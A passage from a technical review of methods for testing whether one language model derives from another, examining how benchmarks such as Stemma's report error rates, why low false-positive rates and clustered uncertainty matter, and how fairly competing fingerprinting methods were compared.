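3. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a shortfall as large as the real one, move the closest candidate into the set and start again with those that remain. Otherwise stop.

Suppose five candidates match the suspect on 46%, 44%, 31%, 31% and 30% of prompts. The first round removes the candidate at 46%, and the second removes the one at 44%. The other three are too alike to separate, so the procedure stops and returns the two it removed. The unrelated candidates serve as controls, and the tester doesn't have to label them. The shuffling happens within each prompt, so a prompt that is easy for every model affects them all equally. This deals with the pairing problem in the z-test.

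In a trial with 455 public models of up to about 3 billion parameters, the set contained both true ancestors 96% of the time when two were hidden among 50 candidates, and it held 2.1 models on average. This took 100,000 prompts. Results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the case, which is still far more than Stemma's 160 queries or the few thousand that Nikolić and colleagues need. LLMPrint also needs many queries, 30,000 in total, because it uses 100 for each of its 300 prompts. A commercial provider might limit or notice that many queries.

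The guarantee is that, as the number of prompts grows, the chance that the set contains every true ancestor is at least 95%. But the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect, so the guarantee is about similarity rather than descent. It doesn't cover a grandparent that is slightly further away than the parent, even though the method is meant to find it and usually did in the trial. If the pool contains no ancestor, the closest candidate would still count as a true one.

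The guarantee also bounds only the chance of missing an ancestor. It doesn't bound the chance of including an unrelated model, the more serious error in an accusation. A set containing every candidate would satisfy it. A second theorem shows that the method recovers exactly the right set, but only if every ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate by some fixed gap. Whether that gap exists is in dispute when the source and an unrelated model come from the same developer.

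The null hypothesis is also a problem because real unrelated models are almost never equally close to a suspect, as the spread from 33% to 64% among pretrained models shows. With 100,000 prompts, even a small difference between them should be significant, so the method should keep adding unrelated models to the set, but in the trial it seldom did. When the pool held no ancestor, the average p-value was above 0.85, although it should be about 0.5 even if the candidates were exactly equal. The good results are therefore evidence that the procedure worked on those models, but the stated theory doesn't explain them.

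The paper calls this p-value a "Non-Infringement Score" and proposes it as evidence in defence of an accused developer. A high p-value means only that the test found no candidate that stood out. A suspect that does derive from another model can still get a high p-value if the tester used too few prompts, if heavy retraining has erased the resemblance, or if its real ancestor is missing from the pool.

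An auditor with a single source can still use the method by adding the source to a pool of controls and checking whether the procedure picks it out. On the first collection of Nikolić and colleagues, with their ten pretrained models as controls, this gave a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.92 when it compared first tokens, and a recall of 0.96 when it compared meaning. Their own test had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.89 in the same trial. The gain is modest, and both methods used the same ten controls, so a poor choice of controls could have skewed either result.

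## Reporting true positives at a low false-positive rate

Whichever rule sets the threshold, a tester needs to know how often it gives the wrong verdict, and the two kinds of error have different consequences. A company that misses a descendant can test it again with new questions or wait for other evidence, such as a leaked identifier. A false accusation is harder to undo, because the accused developer may lose customers before anyone checks the claim and may have to open its training records to refute it. Zhang and colleagues warn that false positives can cause legal and reputational harm, and advise against basing attribution or enforcement on a Stemma score alone.

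A firm searching its own systems for descendants of a backdoored model might sensibly accept a false-positive rate of 10%, which would be reckless for an outside accuser. The firm can inspect the weights and records of every model the test flags, so a false alarm may waste only a few hours, and a miss is the worse error.

### What the area under the curve leaves out

A tester who has scored many pairs of models can compute a true-positive rate (TPR) and a false-positive rate (FPR) at every possible threshold. Plotting TPR against FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

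The AUC averages a test's true-positive rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but nobody would accuse a developer based on a test that flags half of all innocent models. Suppose two tests each score 100 related and 1,000 unrelated pairs. In the first, 50 unrelated pairs score above all the related ones, perhaps because they involve other models from the source's own developer, and the other 950 score below them. The AUC is 0.95, but at a 1% false-positive rate the test catches no related pairs. In the second, 80 related pairs score above everything else and the other 20 are scattered at random among the unrelated pairs. The AUC is 0.90, but an accuser should prefer this test because it catches 80% of related pairs with no false positives.

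The practice of reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate spread from research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) took the practice from other areas of computer security, where it was already common. One of the paper's examples is a simple attack that guesses "member" whenever the model's error on a record is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records with the lowest error, which should be the surest members. It was always right on the 1% with the highest error, so it could reliably identify some non-members but not members. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught no members.

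Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. Provenance benchmarks are too small for such strict limits. Zhang and colleagues use 1% because they have 672 unrelated pairs, and 0.1% of that is less than one pair.

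In their benchmark, the two measures ranked the methods differently when every model received bare text. The first-token method of Nikolić and colleagues had the higher AUC, 0.988 compared with 0.965 for Stemma. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 80 of the 98 related pairs, while Stemma caught 88.

### Three measures for the low end

Zhang and colleagues define TPR at 1% FPR as the highest true-positive rate at any threshold that flags no more than 1% of unrelated pairs. With 672 unrelated pairs, the threshold can flag at most six, because seven would be 1.04%. The tester finds the seventh-highest score among the unrelated pairs, sets the threshold just above it, and counts the related pairs that score above the threshold.

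The reported true-positive rates are not interpolated between thresholds. Suppose a test catches 86 related pairs with six false positives and 88 with seven. Interpolating to exactly 1%, or 6.72 false positives, would give 87.4 related pairs, which no actual threshold produces. Ties can make the limit stricter. Every Stemma score is a multiple of 1/160, so several unrelated pairs may share a score, and a threshold has to flag all of them or none. If the sixth and seventh unrelated pairs tie, the test can flag only five without exceeding 1%.

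A single threshold can be lucky, so Zhang and colleagues also report the partial AUC, the score they used to compare fingerprints of different lengths. It covers false-positive rates from 0 to α = 0.05. Let A be the area under that part of the curve. Random ranking gives A = α²/2 = 0.00125, and perfect ranking gives A = α = 0.05. These numbers are hard to read, so a formula due to McClish rescales them to run from 0.5 to 1:

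pAUC = ½ × [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)].

Suppose a test catches 87.8% of related pairs at every false-positive rate up to 5%. Then A = 0.878 × 0.05 = 0.0439, and

pAUC = ½ × [1 + (0.0439 − 0.00125) / 0.04875] ≈ 0.937.

Stemma's reported value of 0.944 corresponds to an average TPR of about 89% over the range, so the curve is nearly flat. Raising the limit from six false positives to 33 would recover very few of the descendants Stemma misses, which must score below many of the unrelated pairs.

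The rescaling also makes differences look smaller, since 10 percentage points of average TPR change the result by only about 0.05. Scores can also fall slightly below 0.5, because a test that catches nothing in the whole range has A = 0 and scores 0.487. LLMmap, the method for identifying the model behind a service, scored 0.487 for pretrained sources in this benchmark. It found no related pair even when it could flag 5% of the unrelated ones, though readers might take its score for a near miss of 0.5.

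The third measure is d′, the distance between the average related and unrelated scores in units of their typical spread:

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2).

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the related pairs' scores, and μ₋ and σ₋ are those of the unrelated pairs. If related pairs average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and unrelated pairs average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then d′ = 0.45 / 0.127 ≈ 3.5.

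d′ depends only on means and spreads, so it doesn't measure what happens at the extremes, where accusations are decided. Stemma's d′ is 2.95. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, that would imply an AUC of 0.98, and if the curves were also equally wide, a TPR of about 73% at 1% FPR. The measured AUC is lower, at 0.967, but the measured TPR is higher, at 87.8%. The most likely explanation is that most related pairs score far above unrelated pairs, while a small group scores no higher than unrelated pairs, which fits the flat ROC curve.

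### Percentages as counts

Zhang and colleagues report rates to three decimal places, but the counts behind them are small.

| Sources | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | False positives allowed at 1% | Reported TPR | Related pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 672 | 6 | 0.878 | 86 |
| Pretrained | 49 | 336 | 3 | 0.918 | 45 |
| Instruction-tuned | 49 | 336 | 3 | 0.857 | 42 |
| All, with varied deployment settings | 168 | 1,092 | 10 | 0.935 | 157 |

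One pair accounts for about 1 percentage point in the first row and for 2 points in the second and third, so the gap between pretrained and instruction-tuned sources is three pairs.

If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a detection rate of 86 out of 98 would be about 80% to 93%. The corresponding intervals, roughly 80% to 98% for pretrained sources and 73% to 94% for instruction-tuned ones, overlap too much to establish which kind is easier to detect. Six false positives in 672 are compatible with an underlying false-positive rate between about 0.3% and 1.9%, so the "1%" in the measure's name is uncertain by a factor of about six between the lowest and highest of these rates.

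### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The pairs are not independent. All 770 come from 56 models in seven families, and each source appears in 55 of them. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only 21 pairings of families, with 32 pairs in each. If Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B share an unusual set of mistakes, several of their 32 pairs will score high together. Six false positives from that pairing would amount to one observation about two Qwen families and give little idea of how a new family might behave.

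The effect on the TPR could be just as large. Each family contributes 14 related pairs, and a modification that makes derivation hard to detect will affect the comparisons with both of the family's sources. If the correlation between the outcomes of two pairs in the same family were 0.2, the usual formula for clustered data would make the 98 pairs equivalent to 98 / (1 + 13 × 0.2) ≈ 27 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 71% to 96%. Nobody has published the real correlation for this benchmark, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

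Zhang and colleagues repeated one configuration, and the partial AUC changed only from 0.944 to 0.946. Random variation in the suspects' answers therefore matters little, but the repeat can't show how the result would change with different models.

Membership inference has a version of the same problem. Researchers train many models on random subsets of one dataset and measure how much the models vary. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that these models vary less than models trained on fresh data would, because the subsets overlap. If each subset contains half the dataset, the variance that comes from the choice of data is about half its true size. With normally distributed scores and no other source of variation, an attack with a true AUC of 0.80 would appear to reach about 0.88. A known factor can correct this because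 each subset is a random draw from a pool of known size. Stemma's seven families are not a random draw from a list of all model families, so a tester has no such factor to apply.

Researchers often pool the scores for many records and apply one threshold. Jälkö and colleagues also show that the false-positive rate then differs from record to record, even though the overall rate is on target. Stemma's ROC curve likewise pools 14 sources. Six false positives could be spread across the sources, or they could all fall on one. In that case, that source's rate would be 6 out of 48, or 12.5%, and the other 13 would have none. The 1% figure would badly mislead an auditor who owns that source. The benchmark also can't measure a 1% rate for each source, since one false positive among 48 unrelated suspects is already 2.1%.

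Pooling also changes the comparison between methods in the bare-text trial. Stemma's lead there, 88 pairs to 80, comes from using one threshold for all sources. With separate thresholds for pretrained and instruction-tuned sources, each allowing three false positives, the first-token method catches 89 pairs (43 and 46) and Stemma catches 88 (45 and 43). Zhang and colleagues conclude from this trial that Stemma is more reliable under a strict limit on false positives. Stemma is less sensitive to the kind of source, but an auditor knows the kind and could set the threshold accordingly. On these figures, the two methods are about equally good with separate thresholds when every model receives bare text.

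### Fixing the threshold before the test

Zhang and colleagues also chose this benchmark's threshold after scoring the pairs, so its false-positive rate on those pairs can't exceed 1%. An auditor has to apply a threshold to a suspect that wasn't used to choose it, and the false-positive rate there could be higher.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured how much difference this can make. LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed, compares a model's behaviour on a record with that of many "shadow" models, some trained with the record and some without. Researchers usually set the threshold from the attacked model's own scores. Jebreel and colleagues instead attacked each of 256 models in turn, using the median threshold from the other 255.

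The target false-positive rate was 0.001%. Thresholds set from the target model's own scores gave no false positives. On image classifiers trained to avoid overfitting, thresholds set from the other models' scores gave an average rate of 0.033%, 33 times the target rate, and the rate varied enormously between models. Thresholds were much more stable at a target rate of 0.1%, so false-positive rates probably drift less from a 1% target. But Stemma's threshold depends on the seventh-highest score among pairs from 21 family pairings, and a new family could easily produce several higher scores. LLMPrint did set its threshold in advance, aiming for about 5%, and its measured rate ranged from below 1.5% to 9.3%.

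A tester can run a similar check on a provenance benchmark by holding out one family at a time. For Stemma's benchmark, the steps would be as follows.

1. Set aside every pair that involves a Falcon model. That leaves 480 unrelated pairs among the other six families.
2. Set the threshold so that at most four of those 480 pass, because five would exceed 1%.
3. Apply it to the 14 related and 192 unrelated pairs that involve Falcon, and record both error rates.
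4. Repeat for each of the other six families.

The spread of the seven false-positive rates would show what an auditor should expect from a model family that is new to the test.

### Resampling whole families

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new dataset from the old one, with replacement, and recalculating the result. Zeng and colleagues, whose method BReF compares option probabilities, draw suspects rather than individual pairs, because drawing pairs would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. Their 22 suspects produce 411 pairs with candidate parents, and each time a suspect is drawn, all its pairs come with it. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 such datasets. The estimated AUC for true parents against all other candidates is 0.983, with an interval of 0.974 to 0.993.

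They then resample whole families, since two Qwen suspects are also likely to behave alike. The AUC interval widens slightly, to 0.971–0.996. The interval for the average lead of the true parent over its closest rival widens more, from 0.053–0.177 to 0.054–0.216. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a sensitivity check because they have only six families, one fewer than Stemma's benchmark, and a bootstrap from so few groups is unreliable.

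A bootstrap also can't produce an error that never occurred in the data. BReF separated true parents from models of other families perfectly, so every resample is perfect too, and the interval for that AUC runs from 1.000 to 1.000. BReF also identified the correct parent in 22 of 22 cases, and a bootstrap of that result would give an interval from 100% to 100%. A standard binomial calculation shows that this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 85%.

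Each pair in Stemma's data has a family on both sides, so a tester would draw seven families with replacement and keep the pairs between them. The tester would choose the threshold again in every draw, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the threshold. If a draw includes Falcon twice, the tester must not count a comparison between the two copies as an unrelated pair.

### How often a flag is right

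A false-positive rate gives the chance that an innocent model gets flagged. An auditor with a flagged suspect wants the reverse, the chance that a flagged model is a descendant, which also depends on how common descendants are among the models tested. If π is that base rate, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 services, of which 1 in 100 derives from the source. At a TPR of 87.8% and an FPR of 1%, the test flags about 88 of the 100 descendants and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated services. Only 88 of the 187 flags, or 47%, are correct. The table gives this share for other base rates and for both ends of the FPR interval.

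| Share of tested models that are descendants | FPR 0.3% | FPR 1% | FPR 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 97% | 91% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 75% | 47% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 8% | 4% |

If only 1 in 100 suspect models is derived from the source model, a flag could be more likely right than wrong, or the reverse, depending on where the true false-positive rate falls within the benchmark's uncertainty. The exact rate hardly matters if half the suspects are derived.

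Precision fell in the same way when Jebreel and colleagues combined realistic base rates with thresholds from other models. For the classifiers trained to avoid overfitting, it dropped from 100% to 91% when 1 record in 10 was a member, and to 67% when 1 in 100 was. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) surveyed published attacks and found that only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset kept high precision at realistic base rates. For some of the others, the original papers omitted the figures needed to calculate precision.

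Nobody knows the base rate of derived models, and it depends on why the models are being tested. Someone scanning a whole marketplace should assume a low rate. A company that tests a single rival because a former employee reported copying can assume a much higher one. But if the company suspects the rival only because its answers seem familiar, the false-positive rate will probably also be above 1%.

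### Why other papers' figures don't line up

Nikolić and colleagues report a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. Recall is the same as TPR, but precision depends on how common related models are in the benchmark. Stemma's 86 correct flags and six false ones give a similar precision of 93%, but only because 1 pair in 8 in its benchmark is related. If 1 in 100 were related, the same test's precision would fall to about 50%. Nikolić and colleagues also count a verdict as false if it names the wrong parent for a real descendant, whereas Stemma is scored on one given source at a time, with no choice among parents. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to precision and recall because TPR and FPR don't change with the base rate.

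Bruckner, who identifies models by their one-word answers, reports an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepts 7.3% of false ones. At that threshold, the test would accept about 1,975 of the 27,060 false claims in the trial, which is far too many to support an accusation. The equal error rate also doesn't show what share of true claims the test would accept if its false-positive rate were limited to 1%. Bruckner's AUC of 0.971 isn't directly comparable to Stemma's 0.967 because the two tests address different questions. Bruckner's true claims compare two halves of one model's answers, collected at the same time, with no fine-tuning in between. When the two sets of answers came from different providers serving the same model, the AUC fell to 0.880.

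BReF identified the correct parent in 22 of 22 cases, but Zeng and colleagues always included that parent among the candidates. The test could therefore show BReF picking the wrong parent, but not naming a parent for a model that has none on the list. A high AUC doesn't guarantee accurate ranking, either. When they chose 25 questions at random for the comparison, the AUC against other families averaged 0.982, but BReF found only 18 of the 22 parents on average.

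The two benchmarks count different pairs as positive. In BReF, Zeng and colleagues count a model's sibling as a wrong answer because it isn't the parent, and their AUC against wrong answers from the same family is only 0.897. In Stemma, Zhang and colleagues count two siblings as related. A method that gave every member of a family the same score, and other families lower scores, would do perfectly on Stemma's benchmark but could only guess which relative was the parent on BReF's.

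### What to state with a verdict

An auditor who reports a match should include the following.

- The suspect's score, the threshold, and the date on which the auditor fixed the threshold, with a list of the models used to set it.
- The number of related and unrelated models tested at that threshold and how many of each it flagged, for this source alone as well as for any pooled benchmark.
- The scores of the closest unrelated models, especially others from the source's developer.
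- Confidence intervals for both error rates that treat a model family, not a pair, as the unit, with the number of families.
- The full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, if the auditor has enough unrelated models to draw one.
- The probability that the flag is correct under several stated base rates, and the auditor's reasons for testing this suspect.

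## How well the tests have worked

Stemma's detection rate of 88% at a 1% false-positive rate comes from one benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues built themselves. They picked 56 public models with clear records of descent, favouring popular ones, and sorted them into seven groups of eight. Three groups start from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. The other four start from Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 and OLMo 2. The models have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so they are far smaller than the flagship models companies sell access to.

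Each group has a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, which serve as the group's sources. The other six models are three versions specialised for a task or field (by fine-tuning or with an adapter), a merged model, a quantised model and a model distilled from a teacher model's text. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable distilled model for OLMo, so that group has a fourth specialised version instead. The specialised models include several for medicine, one for programming and one for school mathematics.

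The hardest unrelated pairs are the 96, out of 672, that come from the Qwen groups. The rest compare models that started with different developers, so only one unrelated pair in seven resembles a dispute in which the source model's developer also trained a separate, similar model.

### Five methods on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran four earlier methods on the same 770 pairs. LLMmap sends a model eight fixed queries, uses a trained neural network to turn the replies into a list of numbers, and scores a pair by how close the two lists are. LLMPrint's score is the share of its word pairs on which the suspect prefers the same word as the source. Model Provenance Testing, the first-token method of Nikolić and colleagues, scores a pair by the share of 5,000 unfinished sentences that both models continue with the same token. ZeroPrint, from *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues,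 2026), swaps a few words in a code-completion prompt, measures how the meaning of the replies shifts, and scores a pair by how well the two models' shifts correlate.

| Method | Pretrained sources: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Instruction-tuned sources: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | All sources: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.480 | 0.000 | 0.851 | 0.388 | 0.665 | 0.102 |
| LLMPrint (reduced) | 0.428 | 0.020 | 0.615 | 0.143 | 0.516 | 0.071 |
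| Model Provenance Testing | 0.461 | 0.020 | 0.722 | 0.327 | 0.556 | 0.194 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.535 | 0.020 | 0.775 | 0.469 | 0.617 | 0.194 |
| Stemma | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.970 | 0.857 | 0.967 | 0.878 |

Stemma's lead is largest for pretrained sources, where the other four methods did about as well as guessing. Much of that gap arises because the source gets bare text while most suspects get a chat template. If the prompt is "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", a pretrained model will probably continue with "operation". A chat model may treat the fragment as a message from a user and begin its reply with "It" or "Sure". The first tokens then differ even if one model descends from the other.

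In the list of models, this mismatch affects 48 of the 49 suspects related to pretrained sources. They receive a chat template, while the source receives bare text. The exception is a Llama model fine-tuned for summarising. Of the 336 unrelated suspects, 48 receive bare text, as the source does. A method that detected only whether the formats matched would therefore rank some unrelated models above nearly all the related ones, with an AUC of about 0.44. Three of the four earlier methods had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.48. LLMPrint, Model Provenance Testing and ZeroPrint each caught only one of the 49 related pairs, and it may well have been the one with the summarising model each time.

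With instruction-tuned sources, the formats match for 41 of the 49 related suspects and 288 of the 336 unrelated ones. These shares are almost equal, so format is a poor clue to whether two models are related, and the earlier methods' AUCs of 0.62 to 0.85 reflect some real resemblance between relatives. A method that compares wording would probably miss the eight relatives whose formats don't match, which would limit it to about 84% of related pairs. The four methods caught between 14% and 47%, so format can't fully explain the relatives they missed for these sources. Fine-tuning also changes how a model words its replies.

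### When every model gets bare text

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with bare text for every source and suspect to isolate the effect of the format. The AUC of Model Provenance Testing rose from 0.556 to 0.988, while Stemma's barely changed (0.967 to 0.965). Stemma still had the higher TPR at 1% FPR (0.898 against 0.816), but only when both kinds of source shared a single threshold.

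The other three methods improved much less. ZeroPrint reached an AUC of 0.807 but a TPR of only 0.133, while LLMmap and LLMPrint stayed below an AUC of 0.66 and detected less than 10% of related pairs. The format mismatch therefore explains nearly all of Model Provenance Testing's poor results in the main comparison, but only part of ZeroPrint's and little of LLMPrint's.

Which comparison matters more to an auditor depends on how the auditor can access the suspect. Someone who can download the suspect's weights can send it bare text, and the simpler method would then do about as well as Stemma without needing the source's logits or a collection of exam questions. A commercial chat service normally applies its own template, which the auditor can't remove, so Zhang and colleagues regard the bare-text trial as less realistic. An auditor could instead give both models similar input by putting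 the pretrained source's prompts into a chat template. This wasn't tested in any of the three trials, so it is unclear how much of the gap it would close.

### Changing the settings but not the model

An operator can also change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running each of the seven instruction-tuned sources under eleven alternative settings:

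- two system prompts, one a single line and the other a long safety instruction that Meta reported for Llama 2
- two roles, a teacher and the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose manner the model had to imitate
- two instructions to reason step by step before answering
- two amounts of retrieved text, with one or three passages from a reading-comprehension collection placed before the question
- three sampling settings, from always taking the most likely token to a temperature of 1.2.

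Together with the 14 sources under their usual settings, this gives 91 model instances and 1,260 pairs, 168 of them related. Stemma had an AUC of 0.995 and a TPR of 0.935 at 1% FPR. The other methods had AUCs from 0.551 to 0.689, and the highest TPR among them was 0.226, for Model Provenance Testing.

The results for instruction-tuned sources show that an operator's settings can easily hide a copy from the earlier methods. In 77 of the 84 related pairs with these sources, the source and the suspect have identical weights, and the other seven compare a source with its pretrained parent. Stemma caught 81 of the 84 pairs. Model Provenance Testing caught 38, so it missed at least 39 of the pairs with identical weights.

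The 16-token limit on replies should make the two step-by-step instructions the hardest settings for Stemma. The trial included 28 related pairs with such an instruction, and Stemma caught at least 17 of them, since it missed only 11 related pairs in the whole trial. Most of these models apparently still gave a readable answer to the question, which stayed unchanged in the user's message. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for all the settings combined, so it isn't clear which settings caused the misses.

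This trial is easier than the main one because none of the suspects had undergone merging, quantisation or third-party fine-tuning. The pretrained sources have 84 related pairs, but these come from only seven changes of weights, one per family, each tested under twelve settings. The result is good evidence that ordinary settings do little to hide a descendant from Stemma, but it adds no evidence about heavier modification.

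A different team, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), found in *AdaptPrint* that settings such as the system prompt also disrupt LLMmap and ZeroPrint. They ran 12 models under 18 different system prompts and tried to identify each one from a list of 27. When they took the reference fingerprints under one general prompt, ZeroPrint named the right model 48.1% of the time and LLMmap 36.6%. With references from the other system prompts, the figures rose to 78.2% and 57.4%, though part of that rise probably comes from the second trial having only 12 candidates.

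### What a test costs

Building a Stemma fingerprint took a median of about 4.5 minutes per source on one GPU with 48 GB of memory, including 12,000 questions to the source, another 12,000 to the background model, and calibration. LLMPrint took more than ten times as long, even in its reduced form. Testing a suspect with Stemma took 38 seconds, tens of seconds longer than the fastest methods.

These times apply to models that the tester runs locally. For a remote service, the number of queries matters more, because the provider may charge for queries or limit them. LLMmap needs 8 and ZeroPrint 200. Stemma needs 760 for a new suspect, but only 160 more to check the same suspect against another source. Model Provenance Testing used 5,000 queries in this comparison and LLMPrint 10,000, though each of those queries returns a single token.

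### How fair the comparison was

Zhang and colleagues developed Stemma, designed the benchmark and ran every competing method on it. They also tried out Stemma's settings on the same 770 pairs, with no separate set of models to check that the choices carry over. Reusing the pairs probably did little to inflate the result, because every combination they tried with at least 2,000 candidate questions and 40 probes had a partial AUC between 0.928 and 0.956, and the default was not the best of them. The best earlier method had a partial AUC of 0.613.

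The treatment of the earlier methods is a larger concern, especially for LLMPrint. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues cut LLMPrint's word pairs to 100 and its search to 200 steps per pair, a fifth of the usual length. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* reports that LLMPrint needs about 300 prompts for stable results.

LLMPrint did far better in its own paper's trial than in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, where it caught 7% of related pairs. Its own trial had five sources and about 700 derived models, and the tester saw only text replies. LLMPrint caught between 87% and 96% of each source's fine-tuned descendants and between 81% and 98% of its quantised ones. Adding up the counts gives about 628 of 693 related pairs, or 91%, with fewer than ten false alarms in some 2,800 unrelated pairs. One of the five sources, Mistral-7B-v0.3, also appears in Zhang and colleagues'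 benchmark, so a difference in the choice of sources can't fully explain the gap.

The chat templates can't explain LLMPrint's poor results either, because it caught only 8% of related pairs when every model got bare text. Using fewer word pairs makes the score noisier, but 100 pairs should still separate a descendant that keeps 80% of the source's preferences from an unrelated model that keeps half. The shortened search is the likelier cause. The search tries to find a prompt that makes both words of a pair likely replies, and after 200 steps the prompt may be too weak to bring out either. LLMPrint's rule counts a tie as a preference for the first word, which is also the word the search favours in the source. A suspect that never produced either word would then match the source, whether or not it was a descendant. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the words appeared, so this is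 a guess, but their figures for LLMPrint are weak evidence of how the full method would perform.

Model Provenance Testing was tested more fairly. It was run with 5,000 prompts, whereas Nikolić and colleagues used at most 3,000 in their main tests, and it performed very well once the formats matched. Results from other teams provide a check on LLMmap and ZeroPrint.

In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) reran ZeroPrint on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances that Shao and colleagues had also used. Zeng and colleagues reran both methods when they tested BReF, which compares option probabilities.

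| Who ran the methods | Task and measure | LLMmap | ZeroPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Related against unrelated pairs, AUC | 0.665 | 0.617 |
| Shao and colleagues | Related against unrelated pairs on LeaFBench, AUC | 0.632 | 0.720 |
| Han and colleagues | The same | Not rerun | 0.721 |
| Zeng and colleagues | True parent against models from other families, AUC | 0.703 | 0.714 |
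| Li and colleagues | Naming one of 27 models, share correct | 36.6% | 48.1% |

LLMmap and ZeroPrint have modest scores in every row, including the one from ZeroPrint's own developers, so careless reruns probably do not explain their low scores against Stemma. The tasks differ too much for a closer comparison, but neither method beat the team's own method in any of these papers.

### Whether anyone else has tested Stemma

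No independent replication of Stemma appears to have come out by early December 2026, and no later paper appears to use it as a baseline. Two of the papers that could have used it, *AdaptPrint* and *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), came out in August, only a month after Stemma, and their experiments may already have been finished. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* compares its method with ZeroPrint and with two others that optimise prompts to bring out a set reply. Three of its four sources are also sources in Stemma's benchmark. Zeng and colleagues' September paper and Han and colleagues' November paper don't include Stemma either.

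The simple letter-matching baseline that Zeng and colleagues built for comparison with BReF comes closest to an outside check. Without any question selection, its AUC was 0.857 for telling a model's true parent from models of other families, and 0.835 when the wrong candidates also included the parent's close relatives. The questions came from collections on paraphrase, logical inference and following instructions, which are very different from MMLU's exam subjects. These results support the idea that descendants keep their ancestors' decisions.

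It doesn't test Stemma's method of choosing questions, and only Zhang and colleagues have measured how much that method adds.

LeaFBench would be a natural place to repeat the measurement. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, and by their timings a run over the benchmark's 13 sources and 149 suspects would take about 21 hours on one GPU. Among the methods in these papers that need only text and no training, Han and colleagues' own has the best result on LeaFBench with 200 queries per model, an AUC of 0.776 and a TPR of 0.403 at 1% FPR. ZeroPrint reached a similar AUC, 0.778, with 600 queries in Shao and colleagues' tests. REEF, which uses a model's internal activations, reached an AUC of 0.896 and a TPR of 0.634.

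## Cases the tests miss or get wrong

At a 1% false-positive rate, Stemma missed 12 of the 98 related pairs in its main benchmark. Zhang and colleagues break their results down by kind of source but not by kind of modification, so it isn't clear which kinds of descendant Stemma missed. Studies of other methods suggest that several kinds of pair are likely to cause errors.

### Close relatives

Zeng and colleagues looked for each model's parent with BReF, a method that compares how option probabilities change after small edits to a question. For each of the 13 edits, BReF takes the logarithm of each option's probability after the edit and subtracts the logarithm of its probability before the edit. If an extra space raises option B's probability from 0.20 to 0.30, the result for B is ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.41. Thirteen edits and four options give 52 numbers per question.

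To compare two models, BReF picks the 25 questions on which both react most strongly and joins each model's numbers for those questions into one list of 1,300. It then rescales the cosine similarity of the two lists to run from 0 to 1. Lists that rise and fall together score close to 1, and unrelated lists score about 0.5. Models averaged 0.967 with their parents, 0.787 with others in the same family, and 0.532 with models from different families.

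Showing that a suspect belongs to a family is easier than identifying its parent. BReF ranked every true parent first, but its AUC against other members of the same family was only 0.897. A ranking compares the candidates for one suspect, whereas the AUC pools the scores of every suspect. Suppose one suspect scores 0.90 with its parent and 0.80 with the parent's sibling, and another scores 0.99 and 0.95. Both rankings are right, but no single threshold accepts both parents and rejects both siblings. An auditor with only one source and one suspect can't rank candidates and must rely on a threshold.

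Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) had the same difficulty in *TokenPrint*. They gave models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens, read from a layer near the end of the network. The score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share 10 tokens score 10 / 30 ≈ 0.33. DeepSeek had made five of the models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 model. The true starting model ranked first among 33 candidates for one of the five and second, behind a close relative, for the other four. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that classifiers that tell related models apart by their writing also did well on some pairs but only modestly better than chance on others.

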